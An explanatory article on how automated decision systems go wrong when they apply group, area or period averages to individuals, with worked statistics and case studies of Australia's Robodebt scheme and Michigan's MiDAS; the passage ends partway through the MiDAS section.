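# Mismatched data resolution in automated decisions

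## Data units and decision units

Mismatched data resolution is a fault in which an automated system decides about one thing using data that describe another. Benefit offices, crop insurers, exam boards and hospitals all run software that applies a fixed rule to a record, and the record often holds a figure for a larger group, a longer period or a different patch of ground than the one at issue. For example, a hypothetical relief programme is meant to pay every household with a monthly income under 1,000, but its database holds only the average income of each district, so all households in a district get the same decision. District A has an average of 900, so the software pays every household there, including one that earns 1,500. District B has an average of 1,100, so the software rejects every household there, including one that earns 700.

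The decision unit is what a single decision is about. Here it is one household; in other cases it is one fortnight of benefit or one field. The data unit is the area, period or group that one value in the data describes, here the district. When software copies the figure for a whole data unit into the record of every decision unit inside it, each copy is an assigned value, like the 900 beside each household in district A. Political scientists make the same distinction when they move figures from one map to another. Zhukov, Byers and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Data Across Misaligned Spatial Units*, call the units that have data "source units" and the units a researcher needs "destination units".

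Resolution is how finely a dataset divides its subject, so a table of 400 neighbourhoods has a higher resolution than a table of the 12 districts that contain them. Support, a term from spatial statistics, is broader. Craigmile (2014), in *Spatial change-of-support and misalignment problems*, defines it as the volume, shape, size and orientation of each measurement, and Pebesma, Fleischmann and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Data Science Languages*, include the period of time. Two maps with 12 districts each have the same resolution but different supports if their boundaries differ. In a 2002 review, a page of which appears in Paige's lecture *Combining Incompatible Spatial Data* (2017), the statisticians Carol Gotway and Linda Young write that changing a variable's support, usually by averaging, "creates a new variable". District income and household income are therefore different quantities,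 even though both are in the same currency and often share a column name.

### Why the error stays hidden

The income field in the relief programme's database has no blanks or impossible values, so routine checks find nothing wrong. The district average may also be exact. Even if the statistics office held an accurate tax return from every household in district A, the average would still be 900 and the household on 1,500 would still get its payment.

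The last trace of the figure's origin is lost in the join, the database operation that matches the rows of two tables by a shared code. One table lists households with their district codes, and another lists districts with a column headed "income". After the join, every household has an entry under "income". A programmer who opens the table a year later will probably assume that the income is the household's own, unless they notice that all households in the same district have the same value. Zhukov and colleagues remark that it is tempting to treat such a step as a routine merge by ID. They reviewed research on regions within countries published in the top political science journals since 2010 and found that 20% of the articles changed the geographic support of key variables.

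Database designers call the level of detail of a table its grain. They have routinely declared it since the 1990s, but in prose, which no program can check. Nor can anyone work it out from the columns. Karayannidis (2026) argues in *Grain Theory* that designers declare the grain after analysing the subject, and that the same structure means different things under different declarations. Mapping software has similar problems. Pebesma and colleagues describe the available information on support as "scattered and incomplete". In R, the sf package lets an analyst mark a column as constant across an area or as an aggregate over it, and warns when an operation treats an aggregate or unmarked column as true of every point. Python and Julia typically have no built-in way to carry that mark, so the analyst has to remember which columns are aggregates.

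### Three forms of mismatch

The data may be coarser than the decision, as in the relief programme. This is usually the case when someone applies census or health statistics to individual people, because agencies publish those statistics as totals and averages to protect privacy. In *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, Mennis (2019) maps the Hispanic share of the population in Philadelphia and four neighbouring counties. No county's share exceeds 12%. The map by census tract, a much smaller unit, shows that the Hispanic population clusters in the south of Chester County and the north-east of Philadelphia, while other parts of the same counties have few Hispanic residents. An agency with only the county map could not tell which neighbourhoods needed Spanish-speaking staff.

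When data are finer than the decision, somebody has to combine the small values into one, and the method can determine the outcome. Suppose a county issues a health warning when its air pollution index passes 15, and it has a reading for each of ten equal grid cells. Nine rural cells read 5, and the tenth, a city with 90% of the residents, reads 25. Averaging over land gives 7 and no warning, while averaging over people gives 23 and a warning. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026), a review of spatial statistics, makes the general point that area averages and population-weighted averages can lead to different conclusions where people and pollution concentrate in the same places, and that a finer map is not automatically more informative for a decision about a larger area.

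Joins can also duplicate fine-grained data before it is aggregated. Karayannidis describes a report on sales per customer and day that joins a revenue table to a table of units sold. For each customer and day, the revenue table has one row per sales channel and the units table has one row per product. If a customer buys three products through two channels on one day, the join produces six rows, and the report counts the revenue three times and the units twice. With one channel and one product, the join produces a single row, so the query passes its tests on small samples.

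In the remaining form, the data unit and decision unit are of similar size but their edges, which may be boundaries on a map, do not line up. When doctors in Flint, Michigan, suspected that a new water source was raising the level of lead in children's blood, state officials checked by ZIP code (postal code) and concluded that the change had made no discernible difference. The geographer who then mapped the individual addresses explains in The Conversation's *How ZIP codes nearly masked the lead problem in Flint* (2016) that the state's error arose because a third of the homes with a Flint ZIP code lay outside the city, while the water system stopped almost exactly at the city limits. If lead rose only inside the city, and children were spread evenly across the homes, the ZIP code figures would have shown two thirds of the actual rise.

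Dates can be mismatched in the same way. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, bases each payment on the earnings received in a monthly assessment period. *A better fit*, a briefing by the British charity Citizens Advice, describes a claimant whose employer pays every four weeks, on 24 October and again on 21 November. An assessment period from 23 October to 22 November includes both paydays. The software records a rise in income and cuts the benefit, although the claimant's wages have not changed.

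A single pair of datasets can show more than one form of mismatch. Zhukov and colleagues point out that American congressional districts are smaller than counties in big cities and larger than counties in the countryside, so a county crime figure is too coarse for a decision about an urban district and too fine for one about a rural district. In their tests with election results, errors were largest when they split large units into smaller ones with different boundaries, and smallest when they added up small units that lay entirely within larger ones. Whether data are mismatched depends on the decision as well as the data. For example, a district average has the right resolution for a ministry deciding how much money to send to each district.

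### Variance between and within data units

How much an average hides depends on how different the decision units inside each data unit are. Variance, the mean squared distance of the values from their overall average, puts a number on this, because it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,(m_g - m)^2 \;+\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\, s_g^2$$

Here *N* is the number of decision units, *n* with the subscript *g* the number in data unit *g*, *m* the overall average, *m* with the subscript the average of that data unit, and *s²* the variance inside it. The first sum measures how far the data units' averages lie from one another, and the second how much the decision units differ inside their own data unit. With four households in each of the two invented districts, and an overall average of 1,000, the figures are these:

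| District | Household incomes | Assigned value | Squared distance of the district average from 1,000 | Variance inside the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600, 700, 800, 1,500 | 900 | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| B | 700, 900, 1,200, 1,600 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| Average of both | | | 10,000 | 120,000 |

The total variance is 130,000, of which 10,000 lies between the districts. The between-unit share is the part of a variable's total variance that lies between data units, here 10,000 divided by 130,000, or about 8%. The other 92% lies within the districts and is lost when the database keeps only district averages. The between-unit share also equals the square of the correlation between the assigned values and the true ones, so in this example recorded and actual household income correlate at about 0.28.

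The share of variation that lies within groups differs widely in real data. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 31% of the variation in science scores lies between schools and 69% within them. A system that gave each student the school's average would discard that 69%. It would discard over 90% in Iceland, Finland and Norway, where schools differ little from one another, and at most half in ten other countries, including Germany, Hungary and the Netherlands.

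When the between-unit share is 100%, every decision unit's true value equals its assigned value, and the mismatch causes no errors. Some variables come close to this. Pebesma and colleagues distinguish values that hold at every point of an area, such as soil type or land use on a map drawn along their boundaries, from values that summarise the area, such as population density or disease rate. Only the first kind can safely be copied down to a single field or house. The between-unit share is not an error rate, because the number of wrong decisions also depends on the rule's threshold.

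### Other faults in the data

Assigning one value to a whole group produces a different kind of error from measuring with an imprecise instrument. Readings from a poor scale scatter around the true weight, which epidemiologists call classical error, and averaging many readings gives a result closer to the truth. When a whole group shares one value, the true values scatter around it. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, call this Berkson error. Their example is a US health survey that pools blood from people of the same age group, race and sex and gives them all the average. The pooled results are good for comparing groups but, according to the survey's documentation, should not be related to the health of any one contributor.

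Comparing the variance of recorded and true values shows which kind of error is present. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that instrument error makes recorded values vary more than true values, while using group values makes them vary less. In the relief programme, recorded incomes have a variance of 10,000 and true incomes have a variance of 130,000.

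Epidemiologists generally consider Berkson error fairly mild. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* notes that the slope of a simple linear regression stays unbiased when area averages are exact and the spread is equal inside every area. That helps a researcher who wants an estimate for a population, but the household on 700 in district B still goes without its payment, however well the errors cancel out among its neighbours. Often both kinds of error are present, because the average rests on a handful of readings. Workplace studies, for example, commonly measure a few people in each job and assign the mean to everyone who holds it, so chance shifts the assigned value and the differences between workers are lost.

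Missing data are often handled by filling each blank with the group's average, which replaces a visible gap with a hidden mismatch. *Estimation methods with ordered exposure subject to measurement error and missingness* treats the workplace version of this practice as substituting a single guess for each missing value. The practice can also leave one column with two supports. For example, a study of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, used individual measurements where it had them and area averages for everyone else.

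An outdated figure, such as a household's income from three years ago, describes the right decision unit at the wrong time, and a new reading corrects it. Updating a district average does not correct a mismatch, because the new figure still describes the district rather than the household. Data are often both outdated and mismatched. *Spatio-Temporal Change of Support* (2015) deals with estimates from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's continuous household survey, that cover a census tract over five years. Software that used such an estimate to judge a family's income this month would be relying on a figure that covers too many people and too long a period, with a midpoint at least two and a half years ago.

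Finally, a proxy measures something other than the quantity of interest, though it may do so at the right resolution. Cooper and colleagues mention studies of radon and lung cancer in which researchers had no gas readings and inferred exposure from the construction of the house, the presence of a basement or the local geology. The presence of a basement is a proxy at the right resolution because it describes the individual house, while geology is also mismatched because it describes the ground under a whole neighbourhood. Replacing geology with a measured radon average for the neighbourhood would remove the proxy, but the researchers would still not know the level in any particular house.

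## How an average turns into a wrong decision

The relief programme goes wrong because it averages incomes before it applies its rule. Under the rule *f*, a household with income *x* should receive *f*(*x*). In district A, the programme calculates *f*(E[*x*]), the payment for the average income E[*x*], and gives that amount to every household. If it had data on each household's income, the average payment would be E[*f*(*x*)]. Whether the two amounts agree depends on the shape of the rule.

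District A's four households earn 600, 700, 800 and 1,500, an average of 900. The table shows what four rules would collect or pay out there.

| Rule | Total, using the average of 900 | Total, using each household's income |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of 10% of income | 360 | 360 |
| Levy of 10% of income, capped at 100 | 360 | 310 |
| Grant of 400, less half of any income above 800 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| Grant of 200 for incomes under 1,000 | 800 | 600 |

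The plain levy is linear, so each extra unit of income adds the same amount whoever earns it. Charging everyone 90 therefore collects the right total, but it takes 60 too little from the household on 1,500 and 30, 20 and 10 too much from the others. Under the cap, the last 500 of the richest household's income should be exempt, but averaging spreads that 500 over households below the cap, and the levy collects another 50. The third rule, a taper, has a free allowance of 800, and the households on 600 and 700 leave 300 of their allowances unused. Averaging in effect transfers that 300 to the household on 1,500, which adds 150 to the total. With the cutoff, the programme pays 200 to a household that should get nothing. Real benefit systems combine allowances, tapers and cutoffs, and some have applied them to averaged incomes.

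### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. The average of the results is at least as large as the result for the average if the graph of a rule bends upward, like a bowl, and at most as large if it bends downward, like a dome. If the graph is a straight line, the two are equal. The capped levy and the tapered grant both bend downward, which is why using the average raised both totals. A grant that tapers all the way to zero also bends upward where it reaches zero, so the error can go either way. The direction also varies with a cutoff, which is why the programme overpays in district A and underpays in district B.

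Biologists meet the same problem when they use an animal's average temperature to estimate how it performs. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, considers a hypothetical animal with a metabolic rate of 4.8 watts per kilogram at a steady 26°C. If its body spends half the day at 21°C and half at 31°C, the average is still 26°C, but the average metabolic rate is lower, because the curve bends downward there. A swing between 16°C and 36°C lowers it further. Near the coldest temperature that the animal can survive, the curve bends upward and the effect reverses. When the variation is small, the gap is roughly half the curvature times the variance:

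$$E[f(x)] \approx f(E[x]) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f''(E[x])\,\sigma^2$$

Here *f*″ is the second derivative of the rule, which measures its curvature, and σ² is the variance of *x*. The error is zero if the rule is a straight line or everyone has the same *x*. The approximation suits smooth curves better than administrative rules, which mostly consist of straight lines joined at corners, but the gap for these can be calculated directly. Suppose that a district's average income equals the free allowance and that incomes are normally distributed around it. If every household is assigned that average, none has income above the allowance. Using the households' own incomes, and counting those below the allowance as zero, the average excess is about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If σ is 300, that is 120 per household.

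Huang (2026) proves in *A Unified Theory of Scale* that Jensen's inequality holds separately inside every zone of a map, wherever the boundaries lie. So when analysts move from census tracts to counties to states, the variance of the assigned values never rises, and neither do common measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient. Coarser data therefore make a population look more equal than it is and tend to hide need. Suppose an agency wants to bring every household in districts A and B up to an income of 1,000. Household incomes give a total shortfall of 1,300, but district averages give only 400, all of it in district A.

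When census records of individual households are out of date, some economists who map poverty use models to estimate each household's welfare from area averages alone. According to *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, earlier models of this type seemed to work well for estimating an area's mean, such as the average number of trips home that students had taken, but poverty indicators are typically nonlinear functions of welfare, so estimates of them can be biased. In the World Bank working paper *When Aggregation Misleads*, Corral Rodas attributes this bias to variation between households that the area averages miss. In simulations, the bias was smallest when the model's simulated welfare varied about as much as true welfare did.

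### How many people a cutoff misjudges

A cutoff has only two outcomes, so one can count the mistakes. The decision is wrong for every household whose own income lies on the other side of the cutoff from the district average. Let *d* be the distance between the average and the cutoff, and σ the standard deviation of incomes inside the district. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) uses the standard result that, in a normal population with mean μ, the share above a threshold η is Φ((μ − η)/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the average is below the cutoff, μ − η equals −*d*, and the programme misjudges everyone above the cutoff. If the average is above the cutoff, the symmetry of the bell curve gives the same share for those below it. In both cases:

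$$\text{share misjudged} = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

| Distance of the average from the cutoff | Share misjudged, normal data | Upper limit for data of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 40% | 94% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 80% |
| 1σ | 16% | 50% |
| 2σ | 2% | 20% |

If the cutoff is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 400, a district that averages 1,100 is 0.25 standard deviations above the cutoff, and the programme makes the wrong decision for 40% of its households. The average would have to rise to 1,800 or fall to 200 for that share to drop to 2%. If the data are normally distributed, the share never exceeds 50%, because the average is also the median, so at least half of the households are on the same side of the cutoff as the average.

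### The error across a whole population

Some districts lie near the cutoff and others far from it. To combine them, suppose that the district averages are themselves normally distributed and that incomes have the same normal spread inside every district. The between-unit share, written *s*, then determines the overall error for a cutoff at the population median. A household's income and its assigned value have a correlation of √*s*, and the decision is right when both lie on the same side of the median. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) contains the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are both positive, which is ¼(1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ). They are both negative equally often, so the probability that they disagree is:

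$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}\right) = \frac{\arccos\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

A plot of each household's district average income against the household's deviation from that average, both in units of their standard deviations, is a round cloud. Deciding by the average splits the cloud along one straight line through its centre, and deciding by the household's own income splits it along another. The angle between the lines is arccos √*s*, and the misjudged households fill the two opposite wedges between them.

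| Between-unit share *s* | Share misjudged, cutoff at the median | Mistakes avoided per 100 decisions, against a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 35% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 40 |

The error falls slowly as the between-unit share *s* rises, and *s* must reach about 0.98 to bring the error down to 5%. In the PISA science tests, 31% of the variation lay between schools on average. If scores were normally distributed, a system that used school averages to sort students into a top and a bottom half would put about 31% of them in the wrong half. In Iceland, Finland and Norway, where the between-school share is under 10%, it would misplace about 40% or more.

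Cutoffs far from the median produce a different pattern of errors. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and the programme is meant for the poorest 10% of households. District averages vary much less than incomes do, so only 0.2% of households live in a district whose average is below the cutoff. The programme pays almost nobody and misses about 99% of the poor. Its overall error rate is only 10%, compared with 35% in the table, but refusing everyone would give the same rate. If instead 90% of households qualified, the programme would pay almost everybody, including nearly all of those who did not qualify.

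Software that predicts a household's consumption has a similar effect, because a prediction is roughly the average for households with the same characteristics. Many aid programmes use proxy means tests, which predict consumption from housing quality, education and assets. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites results for a basic test of this kind in nine African countries, where the average exclusion error (missing poor households) was 72% and the average inclusion error (selecting households that were not poor) was 37%. Predictions that vary less than actual consumption would explain why the test mainly missed people, since few households have a predicted value below the poverty line. Programmes usually apply the predictions as if they were exact.

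The formula for *s* assumes normal data, exact averages, an equal spread inside every unit and a cutoff at the median. If the spread differs between districts, an analyst who knows each σ can apply Φ(−*d*/σ) to every district and average the results, weighting them by number of households.

### Skewed data

Incomes rarely follow a normal distribution, because a few very high ones pull the average above the median. Suppose a district's incomes are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, with a median of 850, an average of about 1,170 and a standard deviation of about 1,110. If the cutoff is 1,000, the programme pays nobody because the average is above the cutoff, but 58% of households qualify. The normal formula gives an error of only 44%, and deciding by coin toss would be wrong for about 50%. If the cutoff is 1,300, the programme pays everybody and is wrong about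 30% of them, while the normal formula gives 45%. Whenever the cutoff lies between the median and the average, a decision based on the average is wrong for most of the people it covers.

The last column of the table for single districts gives the maximum error rate for data of any shape, 1/(1 + (*d*/σ)²), from Cantelli's inequality. Even when the average is two standard deviations from the cutoff, up to a fifth of the people can be on the other side. Error rates in small groups can also differ by chance from what the normal formula predicts. It predicts 39% in district A and 38% in district B, but the actual rates are one household in four and two in four.

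Skew also matters for smooth curves. *The role of intraspecific trait variation in driving post‐metamorphic survival* is about barnacles, whose chance of survival depends on body size. Estimating average survival from average size gives a biased result unless the relation is linear or all the barnacles are the same size, so the researchers used the variance and skewness of the sizes to approximate the bias.

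### Berkson error

Epidemiologists can live with Berkson error, the kind that assigned values produce, because they usually want a slope, such as the rise in disease for each unit of exposure. Joseph Berkson, in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950), showed that when an experimenter sets a variable to chosen levels, errors in those levels do not bias the fitted line. Assigned averages have the property that makes this work. Suppose that an outcome *y* equals β*x* plus unrelated noise, and that a person's true value *x* equals the assigned value *z* plus a deviation *e*. A regression of *y* on *z* gives the slope:

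$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,\,z+e)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \beta$$

The deviations average zero inside every group, so they are uncorrelated with the assigned values and do not bias the slope. With classical error, noise in the readings increases Var(*z*) but not the covariance, so the slope shrinks.

Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated both cases 1,000 times, with 3,000 people each time and a true slope of 0.8. Under classical error the estimates averaged 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope. Under Berkson error they averaged 0.80, and 96% of the intervals contained it. The recorded values in the Berkson case were predictions with half the variance of the true ones (*s* = 0.5), so by the arccosine formula a cutoff at the mean would misjudge 25% of the same simulated people. In a simulation with 50 data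 points in *Does Timing Matter?*, the line estimated under Berkson error was reasonable but fit the individual points poorly. Berkson error also makes a real effect harder to detect (*Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*).

The slope can be biased too. When Arslan used two predictors with a correlation of 0.5, the estimated slopes were 0.67 and 0.53 instead of the true 0.6 and 0.4. The estimates were correct only when each prediction used information about both variables. Averages based on too few readings also bias the slope. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* simulated regions of 25 grid squares and found little bias in the estimated effect of pollution on deaths when each region had 5 or 10 monitors. With one monitor per region, the estimate shrank by 6% for urban ozone and 38% for rural nitrogen dioxide, measured on a log scale.

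Jensen's inequality matters again when a model is nonlinear. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* simulated lung cancer deaths among uranium miners. In a Cox model, where risk rises exponentially with exposure, Berkson error alone reduced the estimate to 1.67 when the true coefficient was 2. In a model where risk rises linearly, the estimate was 4.71 when the true coefficient was 5, compared with 4.90 without measurement error. The Cox estimate fell to 0.57 in a more realistic simulation, where instrument errors also affected whole groups of workers at once.

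### Whether the errors cancel out

Errors from group averages can cancel out in a budget, as defenders of averages often argue, but giving some households too much does not help those that get too little. The plain levy raised exactly the right total in district A. With normal data, a cutoff at the median and *s* = 0.2, the programme correctly pays half of all households, so an audit of total spending would find nothing wrong. Yet nearly 18% of all households get a payment they should not have, and the same share miss one they should have had. More than a third of the households that qualify therefore get nothing.

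Extra spending can make up for some of the misdirected money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compares policies that use full household survey data with policies that use only a household's region and, where available, whether it is urban or rural. Reducing extreme poverty to 1% costs 45% more with the geographic data alone, an approach the researchers consider a plausible alternative. How well it works for the money depends on how much welfare differs between areas. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) treats inequality between units as a measure of how much a person's unit reveals about their welfare. If most poor people live in a few districts, paying everyone there wastes little.

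Individual targeting also has costs. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) describes a mathematical model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) that includes the cost of identifying each person as well as the cost of helping them. In that model, individual predictions do better than untargeted aid only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Such comparisons are a good guide for a ministry choosing between programmes, because the aim is to serve as many needy people as possible within a budget. But a needy household that the programme leaves out counts only as one fewer served.

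The errors also do not even out over time for the people affected. If an official decided by tossing a coin every month, a qualifying household would get about half of its payments over a year. The household on 700 in district B gets none, because the same district average produces the same refusal every month.

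## Income figures that cover the wrong period

An income figure can belong to the right person but cover the wrong period. Tax offices record income by the year and many American employers report wages by the quarter, while benefit offices often decide by the week or fortnight. In Australia and Michigan, officials spread the longer figure evenly over the shorter periods, then pursued people for hiding income that many of them had never received. Britain's benefit system used a period of the right length, but its start date caused problems.

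### Robodebt step by step

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme in which Australia's Department of Human Services, the agency that paid benefits, tried to recover overpayments from people who had declared too little income. It began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019. By law, the size of each fortnightly payment depended on what the recipient earned, derived or received in that fortnight. The department's evidence against recipients was income figures from the tax office, which often covered a whole year.

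The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes the calculation. Software took the pay that employers had reported for a financial year (July to June in Australia) and divided it evenly among the fortnights. It then compared each fortnight's share with the income the recipient had declared for that fortnight. If the share was higher, the department invited the recipient to show that the declaration was right. If the recipient did not, the software recalculated the benefit using the higher income, and the department demanded repayment of the difference. The decision unit was one fortnight of one person's benefit, the data unit was usually the year, and the assigned value was a twenty-sixth of the year's pay.

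Employers could shorten the period an income figure covered by giving the dates of a job, and the software then averaged the income over those dates. They did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year, and often did not. That detail comes from the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview.

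The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. Under Robodebt the department treated the tax figure as sufficient evidence, and recipients had to disprove it, usually online, for periods up to five years earlier. At least at the start of the scheme, the department's website told people to keep their payslips for only six months.

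### A debt from nothing

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly declares no income for them. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight when she was paid benefit.

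The software divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. Of this, 850 lies above the free area, so her benefit should apparently have been 425 dollars lower each time. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of 5,525 dollars. If she had worked *k* fortnights at a wage *w* and drawn benefit in the rest, the debt would have been:

$$D = (26-k)\; t\left(\frac{wk}{26} - a\right)$$

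Here *a* is the free area and *t* the taper, the share of each extra dollar that the benefit loses. There is no debt if the average is below the free area, and the debt for a fortnight cannot exceed the benefit paid. According to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*, a single person without children on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, received 523.40 dollars a fortnight in early 2016. With that limit and a wage of 2,000, the debts are as follows:

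| Fortnights worked | Averaged income per fortnight | Invented debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 0 |
| 2 | 154 | 46 |
| 6 | 462 | 3,115 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 5,525 |
| 20 | 1,538 | 3,140 |
| 26 | 2,000 | 0 |

The false debt is largest for people who worked about half the year. People who worked most of the year have a higher averaged income but fewer fortnights of benefit to repay.

The actual rules of the time were harsher than the simplified ones. The Department of Social Services' *Historical unemployment (including JSP), sickness benefit & SA income test* shows that the free area has been 150 dollars only since April 2021. For most people on Newstart, it was 62 dollars until March 2014, then 100, and 102 from July 2015. Income above about 250 dollars reduced the benefit by 60 cents in the dollar instead of 50. Under the 2015–16 rules, an income of 1,000 dollars reduces the benefit by 523.80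 dollars, which is 40 cents more than the whole payment. The woman would have to repay everything she received, 6,804 dollars at the early 2016 rate, plus the 10% penalty that the department added to such debts. Under the rules for 2010–11, the first year that the scheme covered, the reduction is 544 dollars, which is also more than the full payment.

Deanna Amato's case closely resembled this example. She worked full time for the first six months of a financial year, then left work to study and claimed Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or over. The department averaged her pay over all 12 months. In 2019 she brought a test case in the Federal Court, and the government admitted that Robodebt was unlawful. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford recounts her evidence in an article on the tax and benefits blog Austaxpolicy.

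### When averaging would have done no harm

The averaged figure is correct for every fortnight if the recipient earned the same amount in each fortnight of the averaging period, including any fortnights off benefit. Averaging also produces no false debt if all the fortnightly amounts were below the free area. The woman would have had no debt if her employer had reported the 13 fortnights she worked, because the software would have assigned her 2,000 dollars in each of those and nothing in the others.

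For people on benefit all year, the total is correct under the weaker condition that all their fortnightly incomes lie on the same straight section of the taper. The errors in single fortnights then cancel out, as they do with the plain levy in district A.

When a person's income is within the free area in some fortnights and above it in others, averaging changes the total benefit reduction because of Jensen's inequality. Someone whose income alternates between nothing and 600 dollars a fortnight should lose 0 and 225 dollars of benefit, or 225 for the pair. Using the average of 300 gives a reduction of 75 dollars each fortnight, or 150 for the pair. An office that netted off the whole year would conclude that it had underpaid this person. An office that counted only the fortnights in which the average exceeded the declared income would demand 75 dollars for each of those fortnights, even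 if the person had declared their income correctly.

The order of earnings also mattered. According to Services Australia's guide for early 2016, students could earn 433 dollars a fortnight without losing benefit. They could save any unused part of that amount as credit in an "Income Bank", up to 10,800 dollars, and set it against later earnings. A student who earned nothing for 13 fortnights would build up 5,629 dollars of credit, enough to earn 866 a fortnight for the next 13 and keep the full benefit. A student who earned 866 a fortnight first, with no credit saved, would lose benefit in each of those 13 fortnights. Both average 433 dollars a fortnight, so averaging would treat them alike.

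Whiteford tested the assumption that earnings are steady for the Royal Commission, using government records of people who received benefits between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Among recipients with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments had stable income over a financial year, compared with about 5% on Newstart or Austudy and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Of those whose income was not stable, more than 90% had periods when it was over 100 dollars a fortnight away from their own average, and more than 80% had periods when it was over 200 dollars away. At a reduction rate of 60 cents in the dollar, a difference of 200 dollars changes the benefit by 120 dollars, nearly a quarter of a single person's Newstart payment.

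Many people also moved on and off benefit during the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point in the year. For anyone who left or joined, the annual pay figure could include wages from months when they were not claiming.

Whiteford's percentages describe recipients in general. The people selected by the scheme probably fitted the assumption of steady earnings even less well, because they were selected for a gap between annual pay and declared income, and working for half the year and claiming for the other half produces such a gap. But unstable earnings do not make a debt false, since some people with irregular work had declared too little. The data therefore show that the assumption was nearly always wrong, but not what proportion of the debts were wrong.

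### What officials knew and what followed

Officials heard about the mismatch before the scheme began. In November 2014 a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the debts could be incorrect. The adviser could not see how the government would defend them before a tribunal. The department's lawyers gave a more cautious warning in December.

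In the same month, the Department of Human Services recorded the results of a test on its own records, covering 866,857 cases in which tax and benefit data did not match. Averaging increased the debts by 13.06% overall. Since some debts would rise and others fall, the errors in individual cases could be much larger. The proposal reached Cabinet in March 2015 in a submission that did not mention averaging.

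In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact after receiving a letter, and the scheme's rules applied averaging to those who did not. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the figure shown because it was their true income for the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then divide it among the fortnights. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

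The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke the law. It later cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. LSJ, an Australian law journal, puts the refunds at more than 720 million dollars for about 430,000 debts. Because the government cancelled the debts all together, that total doesn't show how many people had owed nothing. Besides the errors from averaging, the software sometimes counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

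The Robodebt Royal Commission's summary, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concludes that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. The Royal Commission also objected that averaging undermined the purpose of the benefit. Parliament had chosen a fortnightly period so that people would get help when they had little or no income, and averaging treated them as though they had not needed it.

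In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to establish a criminal offence, and it found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

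On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new class action settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay 475 million dollars in compensation, in addition to the refunded debts and about 112 million dollars distributed in 2022. The claimants' lawyers expect to make the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start making individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

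### Fraud findings from quarterly wages

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed unemployment benefit while working. Claimants declared their wages week by week, but some of the agency's wage data covered a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns 6,000 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims for the remaining seven weeks, declaring no wages. Averaged over the quarter, his earnings come to about 462 dollars a week, so he seems to have had undeclared wages in every week of his claim.

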